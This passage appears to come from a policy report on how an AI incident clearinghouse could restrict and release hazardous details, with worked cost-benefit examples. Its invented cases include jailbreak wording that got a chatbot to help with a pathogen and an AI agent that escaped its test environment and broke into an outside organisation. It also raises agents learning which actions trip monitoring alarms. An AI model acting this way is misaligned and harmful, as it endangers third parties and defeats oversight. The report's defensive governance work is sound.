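CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data or got beyond the one device they had compromised. The agency had encrypted all the information and kept the keys out of the hackers' reach. Still, so many people were potentially affected that the breach counted as a "major incident" under federal law, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA didn't answer questions about who was responsible.

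The press reported the break-in that March, but CISA's letter to the plants is dated 20 June. The letter covers information that companies had submitted as far back as 2007. CISA had never collected the addresses of the people it had checked for terrorist ties, so it couldn't contact them and asked the plants to tell them.

An AI clearinghouse should store the most dangerous passages on computers with no network connection and decide in advance whom to warn if they are stolen. It should also delete hazardous details it no longer needs. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state office to take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about developers' internal use of their models, but its reporting section has no similar requirement for other incident reports.

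The intrusion showed that withholding a detail from the public doesn't remove the danger, and that keeping a large store of secrets adds the risk of a break-in. This hardly justifies publishing everything, since the encryption seems to have worked and putting the plants' security plans online would have been far worse.

### Who can check a secret record

An independent reviewer can read withheld records on the public's behalf. This does little for developers who would have learned from a public warning, but it can help hold companies and agencies to account.

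Legislative committees have a fairly good record in the cases here. The House committee obtained Bayer's internal documents and its president's admission within eight months of the explosion, and Payman's request produced the Medicare timeline. Committees can often demand records from agencies and companies, but they need to know what to ask for, they have few technical specialists, and the party that controls them may not want to embarrass its own government.

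Inspectors general can normally read everything their agency holds, so they are well placed to find out whether a clearinghouse ignored a warning. They found weak enforcement in the CDC's oversight of pathogen laboratories, but the public did not learn of this for three years. Their main job is to check the agency, so they might never examine the developer's side of an incident.

Panels of outside experts have more of the necessary technical skill. Preparing for outside review also improved Anthropic's own account of the break-ins. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, the company noticed a set that its own search had missed, checked them, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

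But a panel can see only what its terms allow, as METR's limited scope at OpenAI showed. Members with security clearances may be unable to tell the public why they are worried. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that these would no longer depend on the developer's invitation.

Judges can read a disputed document in private and decide how much the other side may see. In *Reynolds* the trial judge tried to do this, but the government refused to hand over the report and the Supreme Court sided with the government. When the families later alleged fraud, the courts found that the Air Force's statement could be read as truthful because it covered the workings of the aircraft as well as the secret equipment. A district court also said that officials in the 1950s had been better placed to judge the danger than people looking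 back. Judges who defer this much to officials aren't a strong check on secrecy. They also can't act until someone sues, and a victim who doesn't know a report exists is unlikely to sue.

An index of withheld documents would help with accountability. In lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, American courts often make an agency list what it is withholding and give the legal reason for each item. This list is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. It can reveal a pattern, such as a developer claiming that every date is hazardous, but it doesn't show what the documents contain, and vague entries are of little use. A clearinghouse could publish an index without waiting for a lawsuit. Nobody seems to have measured how often these indexes lead to further disclosure.

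None of these methods would let an independent researcher repeat an analysis like Jang's on restricted records. The researcher would need access to the data itself, either in a secure room or through a research system like the one proposed for pathogen data. There is no record yet of AI incident researchers using either. Whoever runs a secure room decides who can use it, so an agency that runs its own could turn away its critics.

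## Sorting an incident record into access tiers: a worked example

A clearinghouse must decide which details to restrict before anyone can check whether a restriction is justified. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain when publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its larger versions for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from software security, for example that people need to know about an attack to defend against it.

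### When publication helps attackers more

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, those arguments hold in some fields and fail in others. Publication does the most damage when attackers don't already have the knowledge but could use it. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made attack code widens this zone because beginners can run it.

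Publication does the most good when defenders can act on it quickly and cheaply. Software makers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Details about a virus with no vaccine help defenders much less. Sometimes a remedy exists but spreads slowly. In 2003 a researcher described a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace each system.

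Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that openness does less for security in AI than in software. AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

A test that considers only research papers, deliberate misuse and effects on security is too narrow for an incident record. The record can contain a method that has already worked, which usually takes less skill to use than a research finding. It may also show that a company ignored a warning.

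Later work focuses more on speed. Attackers now exploit published flaws much sooner than they used to, but defenders are getting faster too. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an AI system that found 77% of the flaws planted in test software and repaired 61%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, but also to help them design safer ones. In biology, a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

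### A rule for a single detail

A clearinghouse can turn these questions into a simple rule. It should withhold a detail from a group of readers while the expected harm from misuse exceeds the expected value to defence, research and accountability:

N × U × H > D + R + A

- N is the number of people in the group who would try to use the detail to cause harm.
- U is uplift, here the amount by which the detail raises each person's chance of success.
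- H is the harm from one success.
- D is the harm that these readers could prevent by knowing the detail.
- R is the value of the research they could do with it.
- A is its value for holding companies and officials to account.

N, D, R and A cover one year. H, D, R and A are in dollars, and H includes a value for deaths and injuries. D, R and A include only what this group would add, so if the developer already knows about a flaw, telling the public may add little to D.

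The clearinghouse is deciding whether to publish the wording that got past the chatbot's refusals in the toxic gas case. The table applies the rule to that wording. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | N | U | H | Misuse harm | D + R + A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix yet | 20 | 0.5% | $50m | $5m | $1m | Withhold |
| After a fix | 20 | 0.05% | $50m | $0.5m | $0.9m | Publish |
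| No fix, but already on a popular forum | 20 | 0.02% | $50m | $0.2m | $0.4m | Publish |
| No fix, uplift ten times smaller | 20 | 0.05% | $50m | $0.5m | $1m | Publish |
| No fix, uplift ten times larger | 20 | 5% | $50m | $50m | $1m | Withhold |

After the fix, the wording works only on a few old copies of the model, so publishing it gives attackers less uplift. If the wording is already on a forum, most attackers can find it without the clearinghouse, and so can researchers, so publishing it would help both groups less. Attackers would still get some uplift, because an official record would confirm that the wording works.

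The uplift estimate is a judgement and could well be wrong by a factor of ten. Experts may find it easier to judge whether the uplift is above the break-even point, where the two sides are equal. In the first row, that point is $1 million divided by 20 × $50 million, or one in a thousand. Experts who can't agree on a figure may still agree that the wording gives more uplift than that. If they can't, a short delay is usually safer, because the clearinghouse can't undo a publication.

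Officials could abuse the rule when the possible harm is enormous. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and five people might try to start one, officials could claim that publishing an incident's date would raise each person's chance of success by one in a million. The expected harm would then be $5 million, which might be enough to keep the date secret. Officials should therefore have to explain how a detail would help an attacker before they estimate how much it would help.

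The value of accountability is also hard to measure. A legislature could avoid some arguments by requiring the clearinghouse to publish certain facts, such as when a company learned of a problem, unless it identifies a specific danger in doing so.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make, rather than publish merely because someone else is likely to do so soon. A clearinghouse should ask the same question. Otherwise, several agencies could each justify releasing a dangerous detail on the grounds that the others were likely to release it.

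### A record of help with a pathogen

In this invented record, a user with some laboratory training asks a chatbot about a pathogen. The safeguards fail, and the chatbot explains a step that the user had been unable to complete. The developer notices the next day, closes the account and calls the police, and nobody is hurt.

*Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, used a sensible rule for cutting hazardous text. It removed passages that could directly enable harm, such as materials, procedures and ways around safeguards, and kept the model's identity, the type of failure and the harmless context.

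The next table applies a similar rule. "Affected developers" are companies whose products may have the same flaw. Cleared officials can read the whole record if their work requires it. Day counts start when the clearinghouse receives the report.

| Field | Invented content | Who can read it at first | Release or review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month, type of incident, outcome | A chatbot helped with a pathogen; no injuries | Public | Release on day 7 |
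| Developer and model | Developer A, Model A | Affected developers | Release after the fix; review on day 90 if there is none |
| Cause | Why Safeguard S failed | Affected developers | Vetted researchers after the fix; review for publication after a year |
| Prompts | Wording W, without the pathogen's name | Affected developers | Vetted researchers after the fix; retest and review every six months |
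| Pathogen | Pathogen X | Cleared officials | Review after a year |
| Output | Answer Y | Cleared officials | Review every year; no release date |
| Developer's response | What staff knew, when, and what they did | Public | Release on day 90 |
| Fix | Whether Wording W still works | Affected developers | Publish the test result after the fix; review on day 90 if there is none |

The output stays secret because no fix can make it harmless. Suppose that five people would try to use it, that it would raise each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and that each success would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $500 million. If publication were worth $2 million to defence, research and accountability, publishing would be justified only if the uplift estimate were more than 250 times too high.

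Other developers need the prompts to test their own models, but they don't need to know which pathogen the user asked about. Staff could replace the pathogen's name with a harmless organism's and check that the wording still exposes the flaw. A controlled-access scheme like IBBIS's would suit the prompts.

On day 7, the public might read: "A chatbot gave a user dangerous help with a pathogen last month. The developer closed the account the next day. Nobody was hurt. We will decide by 1 July whether to name the developer."

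To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues propose that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. That could work for common incidents. But if a clearinghouse receives only two or three reports about pathogens a year, a suitable category might be as broad as "misuse", which would be less informative than a short summary by staff.

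### A record of an agent exploiting unpatched software

The other invented record describes an AI agent that leaves its test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, breaks into an outside organisation and copies some files. The record also includes the logs and technical details that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends collecting.

| Field | Invented content | Who can read it at first | Release or review date |
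|---|---|---|---|
| Month, developer, type of incident | Developer B's agent broke into an outside organisation | Public | Release on day 7 |
| Victim | Organisation Q | Affected developers | Review on day 30, after asking Organisation Q |
| Software | Product P | Its maker and affected developers | Release with the fix; review on day 90 if there is none |
| Flaw | Flaw F | Its maker and affected developers | Release 30 days after the fix; review on day 120 if there is none |
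| Attack code | Code C | Its maker and cleared officials | Release 30 days after the fix, if most users have updated |
| Passwords and access keys | Credentials K | Organisation Q and cleared officials | Delete after Organisation Q replaces them |
| Activity logs | Log L, without code or credentials | Vetted researchers, on secure computers | Review after a year |
| Tools and monitoring | Tool T, Alarm M | Affected developers and vetted researchers | Review after a year |
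| Missed warnings | What staff knew, when, and what they did | Public | Release on day 90 |

The software fields follow the disclosure deadlines that security researchers already use, except that a missed deadline leads to a review instead of automatic publication. A flaw in an obscure program maintained by one volunteer may need longer.

Suppose that 1,000 people would try the attack code before a fix, that the code would raise each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and that each success would cost $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million, so the clearinghouse withholds the code if publication is worth $2 million. A month after the fix, most users have updated and attackers can work out the flaw by studying the fix. The code might then raise each person's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm to $1 million. If publication is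 still worth $1.5 million, partly because companies can use the code to test their systems, the clearinghouse releases it.

AI systems might also read the record. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends considering that misbehaving AI systems could access reported information. An agent that learned which actions had set off an alarm might avoid them. This is a reason to restrict access to details of how the alarm works, but the public can still know that it went off and that staff ignored it.

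The public could know most of what happened in the agent case within about four months, but the most dangerous part of the pathogen record might stay secret for decades. In both cases, outsiders would soon learn that an incident had occurred, and after three months they could judge how the company responded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favoured a similar approach for models of AI risk, sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

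Someone also has to decide which companies count as affected developers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an organisation dedicated to sharing AI security information, and lists membership rules and tiered access among the questions to settle. A clearinghouse could use such an organisation to reach small companies it might otherwise miss.

### Who decides

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for researchers who want to withhold dangerous parts of a study. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes another for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither procedure seems to have a track record yet, but a clearinghouse could combine them as follows.

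1. The developer marks the passages it wants to restrict and gives a separate ground for each, such as hazard, privacy or trade secrets. Clearinghouse staff can mark others. All of these passages stay restricted until a panel decides.
2. Within seven days, staff publish a notice that the record exists. It gives a record number, the date of the report, the general type of incident, the deadline for a decision and a cryptographic commitment to the full text.
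3. Within 30 days, a panel decides who can read each passage. Its members are a clearinghouse official, a safety specialist with no ties to the developer and an outside expert in the relevant field. The developer can give evidence but can't vote.
4. The panel writes down who could misuse the passage and how, how likely and severe the harm is, whether a milder restriction would work, who can read the passage and when the panel will reconsider. If it can't complete all five parts, it can't approve the restriction.
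5. Each restriction expires on the date in the panel's decision, or after a year if the panel sets no date. The panel can renew it only with new written reasons.
6. Anyone can appeal. At least half of the appeal panel must be new to the case.
7. Every year, outside auditors read a random sample of the restricted passages and publish how many restrictions they found unjustified.

The five written reasons and the rule for appeals come from Navaie. His committee would include the study's lead researcher, who has an interest in the result. The developer has a similar interest here, so this version leaves it out. Navaie would also publish the members' names to encourage careful decisions. That seems reasonable for most records, but members who have read weapons instructions could become targets, so the clearinghouse could give their names only to the auditors.

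Automatic expiry would be reckless for instructions such as Answer Y, because one missed deadline could release them. A missed review should instead alert the auditors and trigger a public note that the review is overdue.

The clearinghouse can't always wait for the panel. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Another 30 days would be far too long if attackers were already using the flaw. Staff should be able to warn affected developers at once and let the panel review that decision afterwards.

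Most incidents involve nothing hazardous, so having a full panel review each one would be wasteful. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let one specialist review confidential material that contains no dangerous content. A clearinghouse could likewise assign one specialist to records that raise only privacy or commercial concerns.

The clearinghouse should also publish its criteria before the first case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company for giving too little detail in advance about what it would redact, which left too much to its discretion. Each redacted record should include a statement about whether the missing parts matter, like the one in METR's Hugging Face report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends this practice for outside evaluators.

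An outside audit is practical, at least on a small scale. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), evaluators read the full text and assessed the scope of Anthropic's five redactions, the reasons given for them, how they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. It still thought none of the five passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. An auditor can therefore report a questionable label without revealing the text.

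Auditors can review a random sample of restrictions instead of all of them. If one in ten restrictions were unjustified, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one unjustified restriction.

### When even the notice is dangerous

Suppose a developer reports that its agent has found a cheap way to cause mass harm with ordinary equipment, and no defence exists yet. A notice that named the type of harm could prompt others to look for the method.

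METR faced a milder version of this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The clearinghouse could cut its notice down to a record number, a cryptographic commitment and a review date. Outsiders would know that it was withholding something but learn nothing about the method.

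Occasionally even a notice would reveal too much. If investigators were secretly watching an intruder inside a developer's network, posting the notice on the day of the developer's report could warn the intruder. The clearinghouse could delay the notice for up to 30 days, but only with a judge's approval. The judge could extend the delay while the investigation continued.

An agency could easily abuse this exception, so the auditors should read every record that has a shortened or delayed notice, not just a sample of them. The clearinghouse should also count these records in its annual total once doing so would no longer alert anyone.

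### When a developer exaggerates the hazard

Suppose Developer B marks 40 passages of the agent record as hazardous. The panel finds that six would help an attacker and nine contain trade secrets. The other 25 would mainly embarrass the company. They include a manager's decision to continue the test and the dates when staff saw warnings.

The panel releases the dates. As Developer B argues, they would show attackers how long an intrusion can go unnoticed, but this would help attackers very little. If 1,000 attackers each gained a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected harm would be $1,000. The dates are worth far more than that to anyone judging whether the company acted responsibly.

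Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting reviewers move material to a more open tier if its authors exaggerated the danger. Penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection of a paper that had claimed secrecy in bad faith. A clearinghouse could similarly start by correcting a developer's labels, then fine the developer if it repeatedly made claims it knew to be false. It shouldn't fine developers for honest mistakes, because they might respond by marking too little material as hazardous.

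Developer B also says its new safeguard works, but that the test results are too dangerous to show even to the panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors mention a claim like this but not use it to justify releasing a model. The clearinghouse could apply the same principle by stating in the public record that the developer reports a fix and that nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Developer B would have to show the panel its tests to get that statement removed.
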